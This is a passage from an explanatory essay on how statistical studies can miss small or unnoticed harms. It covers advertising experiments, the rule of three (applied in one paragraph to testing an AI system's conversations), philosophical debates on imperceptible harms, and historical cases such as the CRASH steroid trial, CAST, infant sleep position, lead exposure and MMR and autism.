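Advertising is a useful comparison because the companies that pay for it have a strong reason to find out whether it works. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 randomised experiments with large American retailers and financial firms that had spent $2.8 million on the advertisements. In a typical retail campaign, the advertisements cost $0.14 per person. People spent an average of $7 at the shop during the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75, because most bought nothing and a few bought a lot. If half of each extra dollar of sales is profit, the company needs $0.35 more in sales per person to earn a 25% return. That is a 5% increase, the same as the pill's effect on deaths.

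With 200,000 people in the experiment, half of whom see the advertisements, the company would fail to find a significant effect 74% of the time, even though the campaign was very profitable. With 2 million people, it would have about a 95% chance of finding one. But the larger experiment would only distinguish a good campaign from one with no effect. Lewis and Rao calculate that a company would typically need hundreds of millions of person-weeks of data to tell a return of 15% from a loss of 5%. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), reports that the typical experiment's confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide.

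Companies also cannot avoid the problem by comparing customers who saw an advertisement with those who did not. They aim advertisements at people who are likely to buy, and even a tiny difference between the groups can swamp the real effect. Lewis and Rao found that similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on advertising, as one would expect if nobody can tell which amount is right. They caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products, where sales vary less in proportion to the effect. But the experiments count against the view that people with money at stake will discover what matters, because established firms with money, motive, precise records and random assignment often could not tell whether their advertising made or lost money.

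### Averages that hide a harmed group

Even an enormous trial can miss a harm if it only compares averages. Suppose a different pill lowers the yearly risk of death from 1.0% to 0.9% for nine people in ten, but raises it to 1.9% for the tenth, who carries a certain gene. If 10 million people take the pill, it prevents 9,000 deaths in a year and causes 9,000 others. A trial of all 10 million would find that the average death rate stayed at 1.0%, even though the pill nearly doubled the risk for a million of them.

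Researchers who knew about the gene could find the harm with about 2,800 carriers in each group, but it is hard to know which subgroups to check. If they check 20 subgroups for a drug that has no effect, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, they have about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. They can reduce this problem by naming a few plausible subgroups in advance. Hammad and colleagues, who work for drug companies, advise safety staff to ask for such analyses because the average can hide important differences between patients.

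A trial can also leave out the people most likely to come to harm. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* found that the design of rofecoxib's trials gave patients with heart, circulation or kidney disease little chance to take part. Yet in Western Australia in 2000, 69% of the older patients on arthritis drugs were also taking drugs for heart and circulatory disease. The British records do not clearly show that these patients suffered most, since Moslemzadeh and colleagues found a significant increase only in patients without a history of such disease. That doesn't show that the drug was safe for the others, but it is a reason not to guess which subgroup a drug harms.

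### No bad outcomes so far

Sometimes a study finds no bad outcomes at all, in which case a simple rule gives an *upper bound*, the largest harm still compatible with the results at a stated level of confidence. If each trial has a probability p of ending badly, the chance that n independent trials all end well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

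When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch and colleagues applied it to published reports on keyhole surgery, none of which recorded a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the risk per operation ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the reports. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on one such report.

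Now suppose testers hold 10,000 conversations with an AI system and none of them ends badly. The upper bound is 3 in 10,000. If the public holds a billion conversations a day with the system, the test is compatible with up to 300,000 bad outcomes every day. That figure assumes the testers recognise every bad outcome. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to 600,000. Even with perfect recognition, getting the bound down to 1,000 a day would take 3 million test conversations without a single bad outcome. The rule also assumes that the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones, which is doubtful if real users are more persistent or more distressed than testers.

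The rule doesn't help much when the bad outcome also has other causes. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who received methoxyflurane, a painkiller. If none had liver trouble, the upper bound would be 2.4 cases per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases, so they added comparison groups of patients who had not received the drug.

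It is also a mistake to treat the upper bound as an estimate. Suppose a surgeon has done a new operation 100 times without a death, and the old operation kills 1% of patients. The upper bound on the new operation's death rate is 3%, but a surgeon who went back to the old one for that reason might be giving up a safer operation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that basing decisions on upper bounds out of caution can backfire in this way. It recommends combining the results with whatever else is known about the risk.

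### How much to believe a study that finds nothing

*Bayes' rule* is the standard way to do this. Suppose that before the trial, people think there is a 30% chance that the invented pill causes its 5,000 deaths a year and a 70% chance that it is harmless. If the trial finds nothing significant, then

probability of harm = prior × (1 − power) ÷ [prior × (1 − power) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate)],

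where the prior is the 30% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. It may be easier to imagine 1,000 pills, of which 300 are harmful. If researchers test each pill in a trial with 20% power, they miss 240 of the harmful ones and correctly pass 665 of the harmless ones. The probability that a pill with a clean result is harmful is 240/905, or about 27%, hardly less than before the trial. If the power is 90%, they miss only 30, and the probability falls to 30/695, or about 4%.

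A trial of the pill with 100,000 people in each group would be one of the largest drug trials ever, but it would have only 20% power to detect the harm. Finding no significant harm should therefore barely change anyone's mind about the pill. Reaching 90% power would take about 853,000 people per group.

A study's power always refers to a harm of a particular size. The trial with 100,000 people per group would almost certainly detect a doubling of the death rate, so a clean result would practically rule that out. People who say that a serious harm would have shown up are often right about harms that large.

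Many studies that find no harm are stronger evidence than one. If ten independent trials with 20% power all find nothing, the probability of harm falls from 30% to about 7%. This supports the argument that any harm still in dispute after many searches is probably small. But ten studies that share a flaw, such as too short a follow-up, are not independent and may provide little more evidence than one. Researchers also learn more by pooling the data than by counting how many trials found harm. If each of the ten trials had 100,000 people per group, pooling them would give a million per group and raise the power from 20% to about 94%.

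Graham complained to the Senate that the FDA treated a drug as safe until somebody showed with 95% certainty that it was not, while most people take an umbrella if there is an 80% chance of rain. The comparison is not exact, because the 5% level limits false alarms and does not give the probability of harm. In the example with 20% power, a pill with a significant result has only a 63% chance of being harmful. But he was right that the sensible threshold depends on what is at stake. A 27% chance of 5,000 deaths a year averages more than 1,300 deaths a year, which would be a lot to accept from a pill for mild headaches and perhaps very little from one that prevents 50,000 deaths.

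### When finding nothing is good news

A null result can show that any harm is low only if the researchers looked for the right outcome and had high power to detect a harm of the size that matters. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. It adds that general questions about quality of life are no substitute for a detailed check of safety. The length of follow-up matters even for harms that are not very slow to appear. Patients in VIGOR took part for about seven months on average, and in APPROVe the difference in heart attacks and strokes became significant only after 18 months.

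Finally, the upper bound has to be small even when multiplied by the number of people exposed. Suppose researchers run the full trial of the pill, with 637,000 people in each group, and find the same death rate in both. The 95% confidence interval still reaches an extra risk of about 0.035 percentage points. If 10,000 people take the pill, that is at most three or four extra deaths a year, and it is reasonable to stop worrying. If 10 million people take it, the same result is compatible with almost 3,500 extra deaths a year.

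To bring that figure down to 100, the trial would need about 760 million people in each group. Nobody can run a trial of that size, so anyone who claims that a pill with 10 million users causes fewer than 100 deaths a year has to rely on other evidence, such as knowledge of how the drug acts in the body. Suspected cancers from low-dose radiation raise the same problem, because cancer is so common without it.

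## Can effects that no one can foresee or notice count as harms?

If no trial could rule out a hundred deaths a year, someone may ask whether such hidden effects have to count. Moral philosophers have debated two arguments for not counting them. The first is that an act's unforeseeable good and bad effects cancel out, so people may ignore them when deciding what to do. The second is that a difference nobody can perceive harms nobody. More data would not settle either argument, because both are about what ought to count, not what a study could detect.

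### Do unforeseeable effects cancel out?

In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves (2016) traces the possible effects of helping an old lady across the road. The helper and the old lady both reach every later point on their journeys at a slightly different time, and so hurry or delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child would then be born, with a different life and different descendants, and these effects would be far larger than the benefit of one safe crossing.

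In 2000 James Lenman used this kind of ignorance to argue against *consequentialism*, the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. Richard Chappell's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply with the same title as Lenman's paper, outlines the argument. We have no idea what the long-term effects of our acts will be, so we have no idea which acts consequentialism recommends. But an adequate ethical theory must guide us, so consequentialism is inadequate. Greaves thinks the problem is wider, since any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

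One answer is that effects fade with time. J. J. C. Smart compared them to "the furthermost ripples on a pond". The example of the child counts against this, because an act changes the identities of more people in each generation. Another answer is that the good and bad effects cancel, but Greaves points out that this is also false if taken literally. Suppose the crossing is worth 1 point and leads to 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. These effects will almost never add up to exactly zero. Their total will typically be about 100 points (the square root of 10,000) above or below zero, so the probability that the woman's help made the world better is only about 50.4%.

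However, the *expected value* of helping, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is still exactly 1 point, because each later effect contributes ½ × 1 − ½ × 1 = 0. The later effects therefore cancel in expected value, though not in what actually happens, and a person who has to decide can only go by expected value. Greaves calls this a *simple* case because the evidence is symmetrical. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does.

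Lenman objects that this reasoning needs the *principle of indifference*, which says that we should give possibilities equal probabilities if we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can lead to contradictions. Suppose a stranger is about to take a book from a shelf. Its cover is either red or not red, so the principle seems to make the probability of red one half. But the cover could be red, blue, green or one of many other colours, which seems to make the probability much lower. Greaves replies that only the unrestricted principle is false. She argues that some restricted version must be true, or nobody could justify expecting an unfamiliar coin to land heads half the time. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), by Elinor Mason, argues that we cannot defend the principle independently but that all practical reasoning would collapse without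 it.

Symmetry does not help in what Greaves calls *complex* cases, where there are specific reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Her main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. The usual calculation counts only the deaths of children under five that the nets prevent. But a child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps 60 years and may have children, and falling child mortality also affects how many children other parents have. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments are not symmetrical.

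Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose that saving a child gives the child 60 years of good life, and that the effects on everyone else amount to either 200 such years gained or 200 lost. If the probability of a gain is p, then

expected value = 60 + 200p − 200(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above 35%. A donor who could reasonably put p anywhere between 30% and 70% gets answers from −20 to +140 years. Symmetry fixed the probabilities for the old lady at one half, but nothing fixes them here.

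Greaves tentatively suggests that such a donor should keep the whole range of probabilities instead of choosing one. It may then be indeterminate whether the donation is permissible, which would explain why the decision feels uncomfortable. But she notes that decisions about which job to take or whether to have children have the same structure, and most people make them without feeling paralysed. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

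Even if some cases are hard to classify, the distinction limits which effects we can dismiss with the cancelling argument. If a drug damages liver cells in a laboratory dish, we have a specific reason to expect harm to patients and no matching reason to expect an equal benefit. The argument therefore applies to the drug's effects on who meets whom in the doctor's waiting room, but not to liver damage, however hard that is to find in patients.

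### One bean from every bowl

The argument from imperceptible differences has two premises:

1. If a person cannot notice a change, it does not leave that person worse off.
2. If an act leaves nobody worse off, its effects on other people cannot make it wrong.

It follows that an act cannot be wrong because of effects that nobody can notice.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) first sets aside cases in which victims notice the harm but may never learn its cause, such as a fatal cancer that develops many years after a dose of radiation. The argument concerns changes that the victims themselves cannot perceive, so it does not apply to these cases, to the deaths from the invented pill, or to most harms that a medical study might miss.

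Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, uses a story to argue against the first premise. A hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each takes the lunch of one of the hundred villagers. A week later they want to do it again, but some of them have moral doubts. One bandit resolves these by pointing out that each bowl holds 100 beans, and that one bean more or less makes no noticeable difference to the pleasure of a meal. So this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, and they leave believing they have harmed nobody.

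On both days, each bandit ate 100 beans and the villagers lost all their food. If losing one bean counted for exactly nothing, losing 100 beans one at a time would count for nothing too. Glover concludes that when a harm is a matter of degree, a contribution too small to notice counts as a fraction of a noticeable harm. If a hundred such acts make a noticeable difference, each has caused a hundredth of it. He calls this the *principle of divisibility*. His example is a person who runs an electric heater during a power shortage, which might leave everyone without electricity for an extra hundredth of a second. In a country of 50 million people, that adds up to about 139 hours without electricity.

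The principle does not apply to every small contribution. In an election, a candidate either wins or loses, so one more vote for a candidate already winning by thousands has no effect at all on the result.

Parfit's case of the harmless torturers is a counterexample to the second premise. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each had one victim, and each turned a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but together they caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every machine still gets a thousand turns, so the victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. If the first premise is true, none of them harms anyone. Parfit holds that each still acts just as wrongly as in the Bad Old Days. The second premise must then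 be false, because an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together do harm.

Parfit rejects the first premise as well, even for pain, where it is most plausible. He imagines a thousand wounded men in a desert, all painfully thirsty, and a thousand people who each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, to be shared equally among the men. Suppose a hundred people have poured, so each man will get a tenth of a pint. The next pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he cannot notice, so according to the first premise his thirst is just as bad. The same is true of every later pint. If comparisons of pain carry over from one step to the next, a man who drinks a whole pint must be as thirsty as one who drinks a tenth of a pint.

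Since that conclusion is absurd, either pain can ease by amounts too small to notice, or comparisons between one step and the next do not carry over to the whole series. Parfit chooses the first option, arguing that people make small mistakes when they report other experiences, so they may also mind a pain slightly less without being able to tell. The second option would not excuse the torturers, because a thousand acts that each leave the pain no worse could together make it much worse.

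Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit's conclusion but finds his arguments highly questionable, partly because they treat pain as the typical harm. Many losses are not feelings. For example, a thief who takes a hundredth of a penny from each of 100 million bank accounts has stolen £10,000, which is wrong whether or not anyone feels pain.

People who accept the first premise have to blame the torturers as a group, but this is difficult. Julia Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why a torturer whose act makes no difference should count as part of the group that does the harm. Parfit had proposed principles for deciding who belongs to such a group, but in 1986 he admitted that they left out the acts he wanted to include.

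Nefsky also discusses a proposal by Christopher Kutz, who holds people accountable for whatever they intentionally do together. In his example, two friends have a picnic, and one of them ruins a flower bed with the blanket while the other fetches the drinks. The friend who fetched the drinks may owe the gardener an apology but did nothing wrong. The torturers differ from this friend because they know in advance what the group will do. But it is still unclear why taking part is wrong if it makes no difference. The proposal also doesn't obviously cover drivers, who pollute the air together without intending to act as a group.

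### Must some single act make a difference?

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Shelly Kagan (2011) defends consequentialism in another way. He doubts that pain can get worse without feeling worse, and he holds that in any series of steps from no pain to agony, at least one step must change how the victim feels.

He starts with a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens for every 25 he sells. Most purchases then don't affect his orders. If 67 people buy a chicken today, the butcher orders two crates, and he would have done the same for 66. A single purchase matters only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. A customer who doesn't know the total has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more chickens. The expected effect is 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken, the same as if the butcher replaced each chicken as he sold it, and this holds for a crate of any size.

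Kagan then imagines asking a torture victim "Are you in pain?" at every setting of the machine. The victim says no when no switches are on and yes when a thousand are. If every setting felt the same as the one before, the answer could never change. So at least one switch must change how the victim feels, and each torturer risks making that change. The change may be very slight. In Kagan's example, the victim reports mild discomfort 10 times out of 100 at one setting and 11 times out of 100 at the next. By the formula for the pill trial, an experimenter would need to ask about 14,700 times at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The victim might well think the two settings felt the same.

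Other philosophers had made similar arguments. Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, quotes an early version by Allan Gibbard, about people who use gas when the supply is under strain. If H(k) is the total harm when k people do it, then

H(n) − H(0) = [H(1) − H(0)] + [H(2) − H(1)] + … + [H(n) − H(n − 1)].

The steps have to add up to the total harm, so the average step is the total divided by n. Some steps can be zero, but not all of them. Concluding that one person's act has an expected harm equal to this average requires two more assumptions, that H has a definite value at every step and that the person's act is equally likely to be any of the steps.

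Nefsky's 2011 reply to Kagan challenges the first assumption. She thinks he dismissed imperceptible steps too quickly. The difficulty resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which no single grain of sand seems to turn a few grains into a heap. "Pain" is a vague word, and between clear comfort and clear pain there may be settings at which it is acceptable to say either that one is in pain or that one isn't. A victim could deny being in pain at setting 66 and report it at setting 67 even if the two felt identical, just as someone might look twice at the same greenish-blue paint and call it green once and blue once. The victim has to change answers somewhere, so the change would not prove that the two settings felt different.

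Kagan anticipated part of this. He argues that the victim's answers are spontaneous reports of how the pain feels, so if the reports differ, the feeling differs. This is plausible if the share of "yes" answers rises steadily with the current. But the current might influence the answers without changing the feeling, and we cannot rule that out from the reports alone.

In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), Chappell answers that people always misdescribe such cases. He argues that either many of the acts each make a very small difference or a few make a large one, and that the expected value is much the same either way. He is clearly right about the bandits, because beans can be counted. Nefsky's objection is stronger for feelings, which may not come in exact amounts.

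### Slack in the system

Budolfson challenges the second assumption, that a person's act is equally likely to be any of the steps. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour buys the rest and burns them in a stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 for the next. One purchase could therefore cause 5,000 extra shirts, but only if it were the month's 18,001st. For the expected effect to be one shirt, the chance of this would have to be 1 in 5,000, but it is far lower.

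How much lower depends mainly on how often sales are unusual. If monthly sales follow a bell curve with an average of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, the chance of selling exactly 18,001 is roughly 1 in 80 billion, and it takes about 16 million purchases to produce one extra shirt on average. If there is also a 1% chance of a craze, in which sales could be anything up to 100,000, one extra shirt takes about 2,000 purchases. The expected effect is then some 8,000 times larger, but still very small. The average effect of a purchase, by contrast, is more than one shirt, because Richard prints 20,000 shirts for about 15,000 customers and would presumably print none if he had no customers.

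Budolfson thinks the supply of factory-farmed meat is more like Richard's business than it first appears. If so, buying a chicken may have almost no expected effect on the number of chickens that suffer, which he regards as a problem for consequentialism. He adds that if farmers bred and wasted even more chickens, so that no single purchase affected how many suffered, consequentialists would have less objection to each purchase even though more chickens would be suffering.

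Kagan had already accepted the principle behind the T-shirt case. He grants that if reliable informants told him that exactly 66 other people would buy chicken today, he could buy one without adding to the suffering. He and Budolfson disagree about how much ordinary shoppers know. A shopper who knows nothing about the supply chain should assume that a purchase has the average effect, while one who knows that sales are far from any threshold should not. In *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020), Chappell argues that it is sensible for a moral theory to permit an act that really cannot make a difference.

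### One act or all of them

Being unforeseeable or imperceptible does not make an effect zero, but philosophers disagree about how to count it. Much of the disagreement concerns one person's choice. Slack may make a single purchase harmless, but not the whole trade. Budolfson quotes Alastair Norcross's estimate that if 250 million Americans each stopped eating 25 chickens a year, farms would breed about 6.25 billion fewer. A government that decides whether to permit something for everyone is choosing the whole sum, H(n) − H(0), so it cannot excuse the total on the grounds that one more person's act typically adds nothing.

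Even Glover and Parfit disagree about a person who acts alone. Glover considers the only person in a country to ignore an appeal to save electricity. He is inclined to count the harm as zero, because it never adds up to anything people can notice. Parfit imagines a morning when only one torturer comes to work. Through natural causes, the victims are already in as much pain as 500 turns of the switch would cause, and the torturer adds one more turn. Parfit thinks this is wrong, because it cannot matter whether the rest of the pain comes from other torturers or from nature. If he is right, the owners of a factory that slightly increases its neighbours' exposure to radiation cannot excuse the increase by pointing out that most of the exposure comes from rocks and cosmic rays.

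## What did later statistical studies find where no one could see harm?

If unnoticed harms still count, it matters how often later studies find them. Rofecoxib caused one such harm, and doctors, parents and officials missed at least four others for years or decades until statistical studies revealed them. In other cases, many people were sure they saw a harm, but large studies did not find it. Two of these cases concern suspected causes of autism.

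### Steroids after a head injury

For more than 40 years, doctors gave corticosteroids, which are anti-inflammatory drugs, to patients with serious head injuries. An injured brain swells, which raises pressure inside the skull and reduces the brain's blood supply, so reducing inflammation made sense. *Therapy of traumatic brain injury by modern agents and traditional Chinese medicine* also lists animal studies in which steroids protected the brain.

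A doctor had little chance of noticing that the treatment killed people, because roughly one in five of these patients dies within two weeks anyway. A doctor who treated 50 a year would expect 9 deaths without steroids and 10 or 11 with them, and the count typically varies by about three by chance. The head injury was also an obvious explanation for every death.

In 1997 Phil Alderson and Ian Roberts combined 13 small trials and found that steroids seemed to lower the death rate by 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 5.7 points to an increase of 2.5, so the treatment might have been saving or killing large numbers of people.

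The CRASH trial was big enough to show whether steroids affected the number of deaths. *Recent advances in traumatic brain injury* reports that between 1999 and 2004 the trial randomised patients from 239 hospitals in 49 countries to a 48-hour infusion of a steroid or a placebo. The investigators had planned for 20,000 patients. *Critical care management of severe traumatic brain injury in adults* reports that they stopped at 10,008 after the data monitoring committee showed them the interim results in May 2004. Within two weeks, 1,052 patients on steroids (21.1%) had died, compared with 893 on the placebo (17.9%). By six months, 1,248 patients on steroids and 1,075 on the placebo had died.

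By the formula for the pill trial, a study needs about 2,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. The choice of outcome also mattered, because the investigators would have found no significant harm if they had looked only at death and severe disability combined. *Clinical Management in Traumatic Brain Injury* reports that 38.1% of the steroid group ended up dead or severely disabled, compared with 36.3% of the others.

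Nobody knows how the steroids killed these patients. Steroids can raise blood sugar and weaken the immune system, and patients in CRASH were not systematically treated for either problem. About 160 of the 1,052 who died would probably have survived the two weeks without steroids, but no one can tell which ones.

A commentary in *The Lancet*, which published the CRASH trial, suggested that steroids might have killed more than 10,000 people with head injuries over the years. At the trial's rate of one extra death for every 31 patients, that would mean doctors had given steroids to about 310,000 people. This is plausible for a treatment used for decades, but nobody kept a count of the patients.

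### Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats, and those with a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats with a drug would prevent some of these deaths. Flecainide and encainide suppressed the beats very well, and a doctor could confirm this for each patient with a heart recording.

The drugs' apparent success made the harm harder to see. If a patient died suddenly, that was what the doctor had feared before prescribing anything. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that safety data from the early 1980s had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease. The FDA approved flecainide in 1985 for a more dangerous rhythm disorder, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987.

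CAST first gave patients the drugs openly, then randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. By the measure doctors used, the treatment had therefore worked in every patient it randomised. The investigators were so confident that they originally planned a statistical test for benefit only.

The investigators stopped giving flecainide and encainide in 1989. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) died during an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is one extra death for about every 21 patients. A doctor with 20 such patients would have seen an average of 1.7 deaths in that time instead of 0.7. The investigators continued testing a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that trial too after more patients died on the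 drug than on placebo.

The extra beats were a *surrogate*, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* credits trials like CAST with measuring "hard endpoints rather than surrogates", and here the hard endpoint is death. More experience with the surrogate would not have helped, because it improved in the patients who died as well as in those who lived.

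In *Deadly Medicine* (1995), the journalist Thomas Moore estimated that drugs of this class had killed about 50,000 Americans. At CAST's rate, that many deaths would require about a million patients, each treated for ten months. The estimate is shaky because many users were unlike the patients in CAST, who had all had a heart attack within the previous two years. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied CAST's result too broadly, to patients with heart conditions the trial didn't study. If that is right, some of the users covered by Moore's estimate may have faced a much smaller risk, or none.

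### Putting babies to sleep on their fronts

Until the middle of the twentieth century, mothers commonly put babies to sleep on their backs. Benjamin Spock, the best-known American paediatrician of his time, recommended putting them on their fronts in editions of his childcare book from 1956 until 1985. Doctors thought that a baby on its front was less likely to choke on vomit or develop a flat head, and would cry less. *Gender-Affirming Treatment of Gender Dysphoria in Youth*, a paper on a different medical dispute, recounts this history as a warning.

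Parents could see that the baby cried less, but not that it was at greater risk of *sudden infant death syndrome* (SIDS), the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby. Suppose that SIDS kills one in 1,000 babies who sleep on their backs and three in 1,000 who sleep on their fronts. Then 997 of every 1,000 families who follow the advice will find that it works. A doctor who sees 100 newborns a year will expect a death about every three years instead of every ten, and because SIDS deaths are by definition unexplained, a death gives the doctor no reason to suspect the sleeping position.

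The evidence came from studies that compared the usual sleeping positions of babies who had died with those of babies who had not. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2005) searched for all such studies and pooled the results available at each date. By 1970, the pooled odds of SIDS were already 2.93 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). Because SIDS is so rare, the ratio of odds is almost the same as the ratio of risks. Yet books continued to recommend front sleeping until 1988.

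According to Gilbert and colleagues, a review of the evidence in 1970 might have saved more than 10,000 babies in the UK, and 50,000 or more across Europe, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. That toll is plausible, because if half of all babies sleep on their fronts and this triples their risk, front sleeping accounts for half of all SIDS cases. *How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article*, a guide for medical reviewers, gives a figure of more than 100,000 SIDS deaths during the decades when Spock's book was selling.

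It is less certain that a review in 1970 would have saved so many lives. Researchers rarely pooled studies then, and a sceptic could have pointed out that the confidence interval began at 1.15, or that parents might put restless or sickly babies on their fronts. The later evidence is much harder to dismiss. In studies listed by *Sudden infant death syndrome prevention*, the odds of sudden infant death were between 2.3 and 13.1 times as high for babies placed on their fronts, and deaths fell in countries that told parents to put babies on their backs.

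Unlike the cases of the two drugs, this one needed no new trial. The data had already been published, but nobody had combined them.

### Lead in petrol

Doctors had known for centuries that lead is a poison, but they did not know whether the small amounts that nearly every child took in, mostly from car exhaust, did any damage. Children with lead poisoning usually develop visible symptoms, such as stomach pain and clumsiness, once their blood contains about 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre (µg/dL). In the 1970s the US Centers for Disease Control used the same figure as its threshold for concern, according to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*. This threshold in effect assumed that lead did no harm below the level that usually caused visible symptoms.

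Herbert Needleman and colleagues tested this in 1979 by measuring the lead in children's baby teeth, which retain it from past exposure. None of the children had symptoms of lead poisoning, but those with a lot of lead in their teeth scored on average about four points lower on an IQ test than those with little. The high-lead group's average was still about 102, slightly above the national norm, so a doctor or teacher would have had no reason to suspect a problem. By 1990, Needleman and a colleague had combined twelve later studies that also linked higher lead exposure to lower IQ.

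Comparing exposed children with unexposed ones would have been almost impossible. A survey between 1976 and 1980 found that 99.8% of young American children had more than 5 µg/dL of lead in their blood, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. This is the problem Rose described, and researchers could get around it only because some children had taken in more lead than others. National test results could not reveal a nationwide decline either, because the publishers of IQ tests periodically reset the average score to 100. If every child in a country lost five points, the average would still be 100 after the next revision.

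McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated the toll in four steps:

1. They took blood lead levels from national surveys of 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016.
2. For 1940 to 1975, when there were no such surveys, they estimated the levels from petrol sales, using the relation between the two in later years.
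3. They assigned an IQ loss to each range of blood lead, based on pooled studies from several countries.
4. They multiplied each loss by the number of people in that range who were alive in 2015, and added up the results.

The total loss was 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, 5.9 points on average. More than 170 million Americans had blood lead levels above 5 µg/dL as young children, levels then considered harmless.

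A loss of six IQ points may not matter much to one person, and researchers have often called such effects "clinically insignificant". Holtcamp (2012), in *Brain Tax*, points out that the label applies to the individual child, not the population. The effect on a population is largest at the extremes. IQ scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people normally score below 70, the usual cutoff for intellectual disability. If everyone loses 5.9 points, the share rises to 5.4%. Among the 20.8 million Americans born between 1966 and 1970, that would put about 650,000 more people below the cutoff.

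This estimate is much less secure than the results of the two drug trials. McFarland and colleagues give the total as 824,097,690 IQ points, but most people in the worst-affected groups were children before the surveys began, so their lead levels had to be estimated with an equation. The IQ loss estimates come from comparing families who may also differ in income or education, though researchers try to adjust for this. The total also includes lead from paint and pipes. Still, the average loss would have to be more than 100 times too high for the total to fall below 8 million points.

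### Measles vaccine and autism

In all four of these cases people failed to see a harm that existed, but people can also see harm where there is none. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a report by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues on 12 children with developmental disorders, eight of whom had autism. It suggested that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) might be responsible. As *Vaccine Safety* explains, the report did not properly compare vaccinated with unvaccinated children, and the journal later retracted it because it misrepresented the data.

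The main evidence was that the symptoms had appeared soon after the vaccination. But children receive their first dose at about 15 months, and parents often notice the first signs of autism at around the same age. Suppose that a million children get the vaccine, that 1% of them are autistic, and that their parents first notice this at a random time between the first and third birthdays. More than 400 families will then notice it in the month after the injection, even if the vaccine has no effect. A doctor who hears two or three of their sincere accounts may well be convinced that the vaccine caused the autism.

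Hviid, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, used national records to follow 657,461 children born in Denmark between 1999 and 2010. About 95% had the vaccine, which left nearly 32,000 for comparison. Over the course of the study, 6,517 children were diagnosed with autism. After adjusting for other differences, they found that the rate of autism diagnosis among vaccinated children was 0.93 times that among unvaccinated children (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02).

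The upper bound is therefore a 2% increase, or about 200 extra cases per million vaccinated children, since about 1% of the children had a diagnosis by the end of the study. An earlier Danish study of different children, which had only 738 cases of autism in total, could not exclude a 24% increase in the main form of the condition. The best estimate in both studies was that vaccinated children had slightly less autism.

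Critics of the earlier research had said that the vaccine might harm only a susceptible minority, which an average could hide. Hviid and colleagues also checked for this and found no increase among children with many other risk factors for autism, or in any particular period after the injection. For children with an autistic sibling, the ratio was 1.15, but there were so few of them that the interval was wide, from 0.71 to 1.87. The study alone therefore provides little evidence about that group.

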